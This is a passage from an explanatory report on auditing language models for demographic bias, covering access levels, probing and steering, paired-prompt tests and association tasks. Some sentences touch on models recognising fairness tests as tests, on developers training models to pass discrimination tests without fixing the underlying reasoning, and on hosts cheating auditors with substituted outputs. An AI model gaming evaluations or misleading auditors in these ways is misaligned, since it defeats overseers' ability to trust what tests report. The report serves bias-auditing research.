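| "My name is Emily" | 0.9 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $66,800 |
| "I'm a woman" | 1 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $66,000 |

If the researcher tests only the word "nurse", C and D give the same answer. The name and the explicit statement distinguish them, because they change D's recommendation but not C's.

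### What varied cues can test

If a single internal variable drives the effect, different cues to the same group should shift the answers in the same direction. The size of each shift should depend on how strongly the cue moves the variable.

Asking a second question makes the test stricter. Suppose D also recommends a signing bonus, and "I'm a woman" lowers it by $1,000. "Emily" lowered the salary 80% as much as the explicit statement did ($3,200 versus $4,000), and "nurse" lowered it 50% as much. If the bonus depends on the same g and also falls in proportion to it, "Emily" should lower the bonus by $800 and "nurse" by $500. If "nurse" lowers it by $900 instead, the word probably also affects the bonus in some other way.

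Real cues for gender may lead to different answers even in a model that uses gender. "Nurse" also carries information about the user's experience, which could reasonably affect her pay. Disagreement between cues shows that something besides gender affects the answers, but it doesn't show that the model has no gender variable. The title of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* suggests that real cues often do disagree.

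Passing the test doesn't prove that a model has a gender variable either. A model without one could match D on every row of the table by using a separate rule for each cue, subtracting $2,000 for "nurse", $3,200 for "Emily" and $4,000 for "I'm a woman". The researcher could catch it by adding "my husband thinks I'm underpaid", which would lower D's recommendation but not this model's. But another model could have a rule for husbands too. For any finite list of prompts, there is a model with enough separate rules to match D on all of them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions.

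Training plausibly favours one variable over a long list of separate rules, because a single variable also handles cues the model has never seen. A researcher who correctly predicts the effects of several new cues before testing them has good evidence that the cues share a variable. But, as with a steering direction, she still wouldn't know whether that variable is gender or something correlated with gender in her prompts, such as having worked in a low-paid job.

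### How far identical outputs fix the inside

Outputs do constrain what is inside a model, and they constrain it more if the researcher can see probabilities as well as text. Let h(x) be the activations after the last layer, at the final token of message x, and let w(y) be the list of numbers that the model's output matrix holds for token y. The score of token y is then w(y) · h(x). When one probability is divided by another, the softmax total cancels, which leaves:

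log [p(light) / p(fast)] = (w(light) − w(fast)) · h(x)

Now suppose that a second model, with its own h′ and w′, gives exactly the same probabilities for every message. The left side is then the same for both models, so the right sides are equal too:

(w′(light) − w′(fast)) · h′(x) = (w(light) − w(fast)) · h(x)

Every pair of tokens gives another equation of this kind. If the activations are lists of M numbers, M suitable pairs are enough to solve for h′(x), and the solution is:

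h′(x) = A h(x)

Roeder and colleagues proved that if two models give the same probabilities, their final activations are the same up to an invertible linear map A, an M by M matrix that is the same for every message. The theorem requires a *diversity condition*: the vocabulary must contain M pairs of tokens whose differences are linearly independent. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) note in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 easily meets this condition, since it has about 50,000 tokens and M is in the thousands at most.

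For example, one model could have h = (2, 1), w(light) = (1, 0) and w(fast) = (0, 1), and a second could have h′ = (4, 0.5), w′(light) = (0.5, 0) and w′(fast) = (0, 2). Both give "light" a score of 2 and "fast" a score of 1. The map A doubles the first number of h and halves the second. A probe that adds the two numbers in the first model gets 3, and a probe with weights 0.5 and 2 also gets 3 in the second. In general, any weighted sum of one model's final activations is also a weighted sum of the other's, so if a linear probe can read gender from the final layer of one model, a linear probe can read it from the other.

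*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models that don't meet the diversity condition or whose lists have different lengths. For these models, equal probabilities fix only the part of the activations that affects the probabilities, and the rest can differ arbitrarily. The paper also proves that, under suitable conditions, some linear properties hold either in all models with the same probabilities or in none. One is a version of probing in which the probe predicts how the model would answer a question placed after the text, such as "Is this user a woman?"

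These results would help an outsider if the closed model's probabilities exactly matched those of an open model. But they concern only the last layer. The rest of the network can have any structure, so a model could compute gender halfway through and drop it before the end. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the theory to earlier layers. They show that independently trained models with matching outputs have nearly the same activations in those layers, up to rotations, reflections and shifts. Their proof requires the later layers to roughly preserve distances, which they call difficult to test. Model A breaks this condition because changing g moves its activations but leaves its answers unchanged. The theorem is therefore of little use for models like A, which are the ones in question here.

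Nelson and colleagues also compared two separately trained copies of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Under the best linear map from one copy to the other, the average mismatch was 13% of the diameter of the activation space. They call the alignment of such models excellent, and it is fairly close. But the two copies shared an architecture and training data, and outsiders have no second copy of a closed model.

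The theorem also applies only when the probabilities are exactly equal. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that two models can be arbitrarily close even when no linear map relates their final activations. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio between two models' probabilities, with each token weighted by how likely it is. Very unlikely tokens hardly affect this average, but their scores can reflect large differences in the activations.

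A later experiment by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, shows how much this can matter. They trained a "teacher" network to recognise 33 kinds of bird and also to encode an attribute such as crest colour, then trained "student" networks to copy the teacher's probabilities for the kinds of bird.

| Network | Accuracy on kinds of bird | Accuracy of a linear probe for the attribute |
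|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Student trained on the scores before softmax | 0.92 | 0.75 |

A student network trained on KL divergence recognised birds slightly better than its teacher, but a linear probe could recover almost nothing about the attribute from it (random guessing would be right about 3% of the time). Training the student to match the teacher's scores, which treats unlikely labels like any others, preserved most of the information about the attribute. Nielsen and colleagues used small image networks and haven't yet tested large language models. The problem is still relevant to closed models, because interfaces that offer probabilities tend to return only those of the most likely tokens.

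Finally, the theorem doesn't identify what any direction means. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that Roeder and colleagues relate two learned representations to each other, not to the true variables behind the data. If one model has a gender direction, the theorem can show that its exact twin has one too, but someone must first find that direction in one of them, which requires access to activations.

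### When predicting the answers is enough

Black-box access is enough in principle to answer many questions about demographics, because they concern a model's replies rather than its internals. For example, to find out whether older people get worse laptop recommendations, a researcher can send many pairs of messages that differ in the user's age and compare the replies.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much access adds to this kind of audit. They trained 1,650 small classifiers and had an auditing network estimate each one's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. They varied the number of queries (from 4 to 100), the size of the auditing network, and how much of the classifier the network could access, from predictions alone to the hidden layers. The number of queries and the size of the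 network mattered more than access. This makes sense because a fairness gap depends only on outputs. The classifiers had only five input features and the data were synthetic, so the exact trade-off probably won't carry over to chat models.

Access mattered more for detecting lies told by four language models with between 24 and 72 billion weights. Seeing one hidden layer was crucial, but seeing further layers added little. More access didn't always help the auditing network with kinds of lies it hadn't trained on. This suggests that a gender probe trained on names may not work on hobbies.

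Predicting a model's answers is not enough for someone who wants to change them. Model C's developer could fix its salary advice by removing the rule about "nurse", but the same change would leave Model D recommending a lower salary to Emily. Removing a gender direction would help D but not C. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests for discrimination can train the model to pass them without fixing its underlying reasoning.

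### Full access doesn't settle everything either

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that a sharp contrast between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms is misleading. Researchers use behavioural data to propose mechanisms, and they judge steering by its effect on behaviour. The salary models support this, since varying the cues gives behavioural evidence that rules out C as an explanation of D's answers. The argument against black-box access is only that behavioural evidence alone can't settle what is inside a model.

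Inspecting a network can also leave more than one possible explanation of its behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small trained networks with every weight available. It found many different circuits, or parts of a network, that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of a pattern in the activations that may go with a model's refusals only because an earlier layer encodes another concept that causes both. Similarly, a representation of "former nurse" could produce both a high score on a gender probe and a lower salary. Steering can test for this because it changes the pattern without changing the earlier layers.

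Activations therefore don't guarantee a unique explanation. They do let a researcher tell A from B, which no number of prompts can do.

### Activations without the weights

Researchers could probe and steer a model without a copy of its weights if the developer ran the model on its own servers and let them read and change its activations.

The researcher would send her conversations to the developer, receive the activations and train the probe on her own computer. She would then send back a steering vector, and the developer would apply it and return the model's answers. Casper and colleagues call this type of arrangement "de facto white-box access", because the auditor can run any process on the model except copying its weights.

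When Casper and colleagues wrote, external audits of leading models mostly relied on *black-box* access, which means sending queries and reading the outputs. They distinguished this from *grey-box* access, which adds a limited view of the inside, such as token probabilities or some activations, and *white-box* access to everything, including the weights. They also discussed "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

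In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users who reveal that they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, she can only collect examples in which it doesn't pander. If a probe couldn't use the model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of user, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander. It wouldn't be conclusive, because Hai and Li showed that a probe can fail when only a few of the test conversations contain a clue.

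Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues reported in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that developers still often restricted external evaluators to black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise called grey- and white-box access for third parties "currently highly limited".

The labels themselves can mislead, because people use them differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents, uses "grey-box" for access to logs and system prompts without any view of the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. It is clearer to state what the researcher receives:

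| What the researcher gets | What it allows | What it adds in the salary example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Changing cues and comparing answers; asking the model about the user | Separates C from D, if the cues vary |
| Token probabilities | Measuring small shifts without repeating each prompt many times | Separates the same models with fewer queries |
| A fine-tuning service | Training the model to state the user's gender and seeing how many examples it needs | A hint about A and B, though B could learn the task too |
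| Activations, to read | Probes and sparse autoencoders | Separates A from B |
| Activations, to change | Steering | Shows whether g affects the salary |
| Weights | All of the above, and any other analysis, without a host | No further models separated, but no need to rely on the developer |

Hosting a model for auditors poses security risks for the developer. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of activations and weights could let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model, and they say that designing a service that is both flexible and secure is an open problem. Charnock and colleagues note that even token probabilities can reveal details such as a model's size. They expect that tools for private computation will need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

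The researcher also has to trust that the results come from the model being studied. Goyal and colleagues tested a simple form of cheating, in which a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's activations was decisive for detecting this, and the early hidden layers helped most. They ran this test on 1,500 small classifiers, not on language models, but the result suggests that activations could help an auditor check a host's honesty as well as study the model.

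## Changing a demographic cue and comparing the answers

An outsider who can't read a closed model's activations can still change a demographic cue in a message and see whether the reply changes. This *paired-prompt test* directly measures the edit's effect on the answers. Its value as evidence about an internal representation depends on what else the edit changed besides the cue.

### From résumés to prompts

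The method comes from research on employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers, giving each résumé a White-sounding or Black-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names got about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with Black-sounding names got about one for every 15. Because the names were assigned at random, the gap can be attributed to them rather than to other differences between the résumés.

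The two economists picked names that were much more common among babies of one race than the other in Massachusetts birth records from the 1970s. They then asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each name, and dropped names like Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many of those people didn't associate with Black people. They also found that a name's callback rate had little relation to the education of the mothers who had chosen it, so employers probably weren't reacting to social class.

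Language models suit this design because a researcher can send the same prompt as often as she likes. She writes a base prompt, adds different demographic cues to make two or more versions, and keeps the original as a baseline. She then collects many replies to each prompt and estimates how the replies differ.

The cue can also be a dialect instead of a name. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., Nature, 2024) compared texts in African American English with texts in standard American English. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) summarize the result in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, writing that stating a person's group drew a kinder response than conveying it indirectly. Many later studies have therefore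 compared explicit and indirect cues.

### How noise hides a small effect

A simplified version of Ruth's question, "My laptop is too slow. Which one should I buy?", serves as the baseline. The researcher makes one version that begins "I'm 30" and another that begins "I'm 68". She sends each of the three versions 20 times, always in a new chat, and counts how often the reply recommends a basic, low-powered laptop.

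| Version | Replies recommending a basic laptop |
|---|---|
| No age given | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| "I'm 30" | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| "I'm 68" | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The estimated effect of the age cue is 40% − 30% = 10 percentage points. The baseline suggests that the older cue is responsible, since the younger one changed nothing. But a model draws its words at random, so another 20 replies would give different counts. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary between repeats of the experiment, is:

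√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 20) = √0.0225 = 0.15

The 95% interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −19 to +39 points. The replies are therefore consistent with both a model that ignores age and one with a serious age bias. Even if the true rates are 30% and 40%, roughly one experiment in five would make the *younger* user look more likely to get the basic laptop. The researcher would need about 350 replies per version for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and 2,000 to measure it to within 3 points. She would also need other base prompts, because repeating one question only shows how the model answers that question.

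Many audits instead report a *flip rate*, which is how often the answer changes when the cue changes. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is a poor measure of a small effect. Suppose the model recommends the basic laptop in 40% of replies to "I'm 68" and 30% of replies to "I'm 30", and the researcher pairs each reply to the first with a reply to the second. Only the older user gets the basic laptop in 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of pairs, and only the younger user does in 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. The flip rate is the sum, 46%, even though the two recommendation rates differ by only 10 percentage points.

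However, two replies to the same prompt would also often disagree, 42% of the time for "I'm 30" and 48% for "I'm 68", or 45% on average. Bellibatlu and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no outcomes, the expected flip rate between two prompts is this average plus the square of the true effect, which here is 0.1² = 0.01. A 10-point bias therefore adds only one point to the flip rate, making it 46%. A researcher who used only the 48% as her baseline would find fewer flips than she expected from chance. She should instead compare the 28% of pairs that flip one way with the 18% that flip the other way, because the difference is the 10-point effect.

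Real models also give different answers to the same input, at rates that depend on the task and the model. When Bellibatlu and colleagues re-ran identical cases through a clinical agent, the decision changed in 8.7% of pairs overall, and in 17.9% for decisions about whether to be cautious with a controlled drug. The overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. Some interfaces let researchers turn off random sampling, but one hosted model's answers still varied when they did.

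A further control is to swap the cue for another one from the same group. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, replaced names like Keisha with names like Aaliyah, both typical of Black women. If such a swap changes the answers as much as changing the patient's gender does, the gender result is weak evidence that gender itself affects the answers.

### Recent tests of closed models

Vohra and Ravikiran applied the résumé design to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 base profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency triage, and paired each one with 40 names that signalled race and gender. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four.

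Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons after correcting for multiple testing. In hiring, Black-sounding names received ratings 0.047 points higher than White-sounding ones, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The null result is much better supported than most because they also planted artificial biases in the triage rankings to test whether their method would detect them. The method estimated a planted gap of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller gap included zero, so the method could easily miss a bias of that size.

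The models could also often identify the request as a test. When four applications were identical except for the name, the models ranked them equal every time. Vohra and Ravikiran later showed the models the request and asked what it was for, and the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also described it this way when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the otherwise identical text may have revealed the test. The figure was 2% when the applications also differed in quality, and zero when an application was shown alone, as in the rating task.

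A model can learn to be careful when a prompt names a group but not when the prompt only hints at one. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewriting a benchmark of questions about pairs of people. In one story, an old man and a younger man discuss an event, and the question is which of them has trouble remembering things. The story doesn't say, so the correct answer is "unknown". The rewritten version calls them Person A and Person B and indicates their ages only by saying that A has wrinkles and B has smooth skin.

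Vedula and colleagues collected 140 candidate cues from a database of common associations and kept the 60 that human annotators reliably linked to the intended group. No race cue passed this check, so the benchmark covers only age, gender, region, religion, caste and socioeconomic status. The bias score runs from −1 to 1. It is zero if the model always answers "unknown" or if its other answers match stereotypes as often as they contradict them.

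| Model | "Unknown" answers, group stated | "Unknown" answers, group implied | Bias score, group stated | Bias score, group implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Average of eight open models | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The open models gave much more stereotyped answers when the cues were indirect. The three closed models guessed more often, but their bias scores changed little. GPT-5-mini named one of the two people in 58% of the cases with indirect cues, and slightly more than half of those guesses fitted the stereotype. Claude guessed less often, but about two thirds of its guesses fitted the stereotype. Caste was the worst category for the open models, and Claude and Gemini also showed clear bias on it, with scores of 0.23 and 0.15.

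The results for closed models are less certain. To save money, Vedula and colleagues tested these models on only 600 questions. They also ran a control that replaced the demographic cues with neutral facts, such as owning a blue pen, but only on the open models. We therefore don't know how often GPT-5-mini would name someone because of a blue pen. The questions are also about characters in a story, so they test a model's associations with groups, not what it assumes about its user.

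### Four kinds of cue for the same group

A test that uses only names may measure how a model treats names rather than how it treats race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, by Tonneau and colleagues, is the largest attempt to check this. They started from 501 questions in which users asked for advice about health, salaries or the law, and varied details such as symptoms, jobs and cities to produce 14,440 base prompts. The user's race and gender should make no difference to the answers to these prompts. The models had to answer yes or no, or give a salary.

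Each base prompt then got one of four kinds of cue:

- **Name:** a line marked as memory that gives the user's first name, such as Tyrone, drawn from one of three published lists.
- **Dialect:** the question itself, translated into African American Vernacular English by GPT-5 nano. A native speaker reviewed the translations.
- **Dialogue history:** an earlier conversation with a real person from the group, placed before the question.
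- **Explicit statement:** a memory line such as "User is a Black male".

This made 14.8 million prompts, which Tonneau and colleagues ran on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For each base prompt, they subtracted the answer without a cue from the average answer with one, which gave a list of shifts for every cue, such as +$2,000 for one job and −$500 for another. They then calculated the correlation, r, between pairs of lists. It is 1 if two cues raise and lower the answers to the same prompts in the same proportions, and 0 if the shifts are unrelated.

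| Lists of shifts compared | Average r |
|---|---|
| Names for the same group from different lists | 0.99 |
| Dialogue histories for the same group from two datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements for the same group | 0.84 |
| Dialogue histories and other cues for the same group | 0.7 |
| Dialect and other cues for the same group | 0.49 |
| **Same group, different kinds of cue** | **0.66** |
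| **Black and White versions of the same kind of cue** | **0.98** |

The last two rows bear on *construct validity*, which is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to. If a school gives its pupils multiple-choice and essay exams in both algebra and history, the two algebra exams should rank pupils similarly (*convergent validity*), and the algebra and history exams should rank them differently (*discriminant validity*). If the two multiple-choice exams agreed at 0.98 and the two algebra exams at only 0.66, the school would conclude that the exams mostly measured skill at a certain format. Here, the kind of cue corresponds to the exam format, and race corresponds to the subject.

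These correlations ignore constant differences, so a model that recommended exactly $2,000 less to every Black user could still score 1 in the last row. Tonneau and colleagues therefore needed to compare average answers as well. Every list also subtracts the same baseline answers, which come from one run per prompt for GPT-5.2 and three for the other models, so random variation in the baseline pushes all the correlations up. Each prompt had only one dialect version, compared with many names, so random variation probably explains part of the low figure for dialect. The gap between 0.66 and 0.98 is still hard to explain this way, because random variation in the baseline affects both figures.

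Comparisons of the average answers were just as unstable. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic that Tonneau and colleagues examined, at least one kind of cue favoured Black users while another favoured White users, with intervals that didn't overlap. The same happened for gender. An auditor who used just one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap 32% of the time, and of the gender gap 23% of the time. With so many prompts, even tiny gaps can count as reversals, so the direction is unreliable but the gaps aren't necessarily large.

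Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, reached a similar conclusion with seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and tasks that included writing about political issues. Average answers to different cues were highly correlated, but the cues led to different findings about which groups fared better. Explicit statements produced the largest differences between groups, but they are also among the cues real users are least likely to provide.

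### What this implies about a "race variable"

If race cues affected GPT-5.2's answers only through one race variable, like the gender variable in salary model D, weak and strong cues would shift the answers by different amounts but in the same pattern, and the correlation between the shifts would be close to 1. The actual correlations rule this out, but such a variable could still exist and account for part of the effect. Even the 0.84 correlation between names and explicit statements is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because both cues used the same memory line, which may have changed the answers regardless of what it contained.

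Some cues may never have reached such a variable. Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to classify the user as Black, White or unknown:

| Cue for a Black user | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Dialogue history | under 2% | under 2% |

The figures are the share of prompts in which the model answered "Black", and the ranges cover the three lists of names. Asking a model is an imperfect way to learn what it infers, but these rates suggest that many name-based tests change the user's race in the researcher's design with little effect on the race the model infers. Without any cue, Llama labelled nearly every user White, so its baseline wasn't neutral, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown".

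The model's own label predicted its advice better than the race the researchers meant the prompt to convey. When GPT-5.2 labelled a user Black rather than White, it recommended a salary $1,239 higher on average, after controlling for the base prompt, the intended race and the reading level. The intended race had no significant effect. These results are consistent with GPT-5.2 forming an estimate of race that affects its salary advice, but also with certain words leading separately to the label and to a higher salary.

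A cue can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't label the user's race. OLMo 2 never labelled a user Black on the basis of dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than the other two models' advice. Its average answers to the dialect prompts were 4% and 8% higher than to the standard English prompts on two topics, and 8% lower on the third.

### What else a cue changes

Changing a cue for race always changes something else too. Names, for example, also suggest class, age and sometimes whether someone was born abroad. Bertrand and Mullainathan could check for the effect of class among the names they used, but their result doesn't carry over to other lists or to how a model interprets names.

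Reading level is another confound. The kind of cue explained 45% of the variation in the prompts' reading level, measured in US school grades. Using an earlier conversation as the cue raised it by about five grades, and translating the prompt into dialect lowered it by more than half a grade. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and topic. A researcher who finds that dialect lowers salary advice would have to separate the effect of simpler sentences from the effect of the model associating the dialect with a group.

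Topic is also a confound. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that it predicted a model's advice better than the user's group did. Differences between demographic groups were at most two yes-or-no questions in 50, while individual conversations changed the share of "yes" answers by up to 50 percentage points.

The design of the test can also introduce confounds. In a side experiment on wording, Vohra and Ravikiran's schedule paired Black-sounding names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points against 3.39 for the others. This made the names appear to lower ratings by 0.32 points, but the gap fell to 0.01 when they compared the same applications.

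Removing obvious demographic cues doesn't necessarily remove the demographic information. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that 18 models tended to rank demographic groups in a similar order even when the résumés were anonymised and contained only subtle sociocultural markers. According to *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), *Small Changes, Big Impact* attributed the models' guesses about ethnicity mainly to the listed languages, which a recruiter could delete.

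Chen and Xiao gave all their résumés the same language entry. They wrote 20 base résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in a short section on community involvement and interests. Some versions pointed to an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, with cues that ranged from explicit to faint. Nine open models identified the intended background 76% of the time overall, and every time when the cues were explicit. With the faintest cues, accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across models.

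Yet the models barely used this information when they scored the résumés for suitability. Scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. The experiment shows that such cues can survive redaction, but it included no closed models, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5.2 or Claude would pick them up.

### How the question is asked

Chen and Xiao also compared résumés in pairs. When the models had to choose one, they selected minority candidates at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. The gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie, which seven of the nine did at least 94% of the time. Under forced choice, the models usually picked whichever résumé came first. They also preferred résumés whose extra section mentioned no ethnic background, which suggests that they favored complete documents. Vohra and Ravikiran found an advantage to being listed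 first too, of about 0.11 rank positions. This effect was at least as large as any demographic effect they measured, though the difference between the two was within the margin of error.

*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares ten bias tests on the same ten leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Eight of the tests detected occupational gender bias. But the tests agreed no better than chance about which models were the most biased, and they often disagreed on the direction of the bias. When the models had to choose between equal candidates, they mostly favoured women, while their free-form writing leaned towards male stereotypes. The other two tests are widely used and consist of direct questions about stereotypes. They revealed very little because the models had mostly learned to answer "unknown" or "equal".

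Adding six weaker models made some of the tests more consistent with themselves but not with each other. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things. A single test can therefore show that a particular kind of bias exists, but ranking models by it would be misleading.

### Better tests, and what a null result leaves open

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users would actually produce and reporting the results for each cue and the range, instead of one pooled number. They also suggest checking, before the test, how often the model infers the group from each cue, how the cue changes the language, and what other social traits it may convey. Vohra and Ravikiran add planted biases, several answer formats, and a check that every group sees equally good applications.

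Young and Matthews (2026) followed several of these practices in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*. They gave 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same pain cases with the patient's race and sex either stated or implied by a name. They used two names for each group and measured how much each model varied on its own. None of the 1,386 comparisons in this part of the study was significant after correction. The model and settings mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. Depending on the configuration, the same White male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

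Racial differences in pain ratings stayed within one point on a ten-point scale, which is good evidence against large differences. The evidence about opioids is weaker. In a first experiment with four open models, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to patients.

A test can also find no effect because the model missed the cue. GPT-5.2 labelled users with typically Black names as Black in at most 36% of cases, so a name test that finds no effect may have tested the model's treatment of race on only a minority of its prompts. Opposite effects can also cancel out, for example if a model favours women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs. Results from a programming interface may not match those from the consumer app, which adds its own instructions and filters.

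If none of these explanations applies, the researcher can conclude that the cue has little effect on the answers she tested. The model could still estimate the user's gender without using the estimate, as salary model A does.

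## Asking the model what it assumes about the user

A paired-prompt test shows whether a cue changes the answers, but not what the model assumed about the user. To find that out, Ruth could ask the model. "How old do you think I am?" works on any closed model, and so do less obvious versions of the question. Researchers have used three kinds of question, which measure different things.

| Kind of question | Example | What the answer mostly measures |
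|---|---|---|
| Association task | "Write 'old' or 'young' after each of these words" | What the model links with a group, with no user involved |
| Direct question | "How old do you think I am?" | How well the model can guess, and whether it will state the guess |
| Indirect question | "What exercise should I take up?" | What the model assumes about this user when the answer depends on it |

### Association tasks

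Bai and her colleagues designed an association task for closed models because they couldn't read those models' internal states. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, describe the final version, which an earlier draft had introduced under the title *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. They give the model a shuffled list of words and tell it to write one of two group labels after each. In one run, the list held seven humanities subjects and seven sciences, and the labels were "girl" and "boy". GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of the humanities subjects and "boy" after five of the sciences. The score adds the two shares and subtracts 1:

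5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A model scores 1 if every label fits the stereotype, 0 if it spreads the labels evenly, and −1 if every label contradicts the stereotype.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for 21 stereotypes and found a consistent bias on 19 of them. On an ordinary bias benchmark, GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of the ambiguous questions. But when it had to write "white" or "black" after each of eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words, it put "white" after all the pleasant ones and "black" after all the unpleasant ones.

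A slight leaning could easily produce a perfect score like this, because the model writes all 16 labels in one reply and each label becomes part of the text that it continues. Once it has written "black" after "horrible" and "white" after "lovely", the most predictable continuation is to keep the same pattern. The instructions also offer no way to leave a word unlabelled.

"Black" and "white" can mean colours as well as races. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that models trained to avoid harmful answers often fail to represent race internally, and that this failure leads to stereotyped outputs. If they are right, a model may pair "black" with "horrible" partly because its activations don't mark the word as a race, and a high association score would be poor evidence that the model represents race.

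The score can also change a great deal while the weights stay the same. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran 15 of the stereotypes 50 times each, with and without *reasoning*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These are the average scores:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
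|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. The Claude comparison is cleaner because Apsel and Jones only switched reasoning on and off. They then repeated the test with words unrelated to social groups, such as "cause", which is neutral but tends to appear near unpleasant words. Reasoning didn't lower those scores, so it seems to counteract stereotypes in particular, probably because developers have trained some models to notice them. The benefit varies between models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, which tested ten models on medical versions of the same test, reports average scores of 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status, and step-by-step reasoning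 didn't lower them significantly.

Two newer designs fix particular weaknesses of the test. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. It modelled refusals separately from answers, because a model that refuses to pair some words can otherwise look less biased than it is. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025) counts the reasoning tokens a model uses on each pairing. Extra tokens for a pairing that goes against a stereotype correspond to slower reactions in the Implicit Association Test.

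Bai and colleagues tested whether the associations affect decisions by having GPT-4 sort the words and then, in the same prompt, invent two people and divide two tasks between them. For example, it had to assign Julia and Ben to lead discussions at two workshops, one on weddings and one on management. Each extra point on the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped choice by about 2.7, which would turn even odds into a 73% chance. However, GPT-4's word list was still in its context when it made the choice, so it may just have been consistent with what it had already written. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decision task mirrors the association test, and that they can only offer hypotheses about the mechanism.

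### Direct questions

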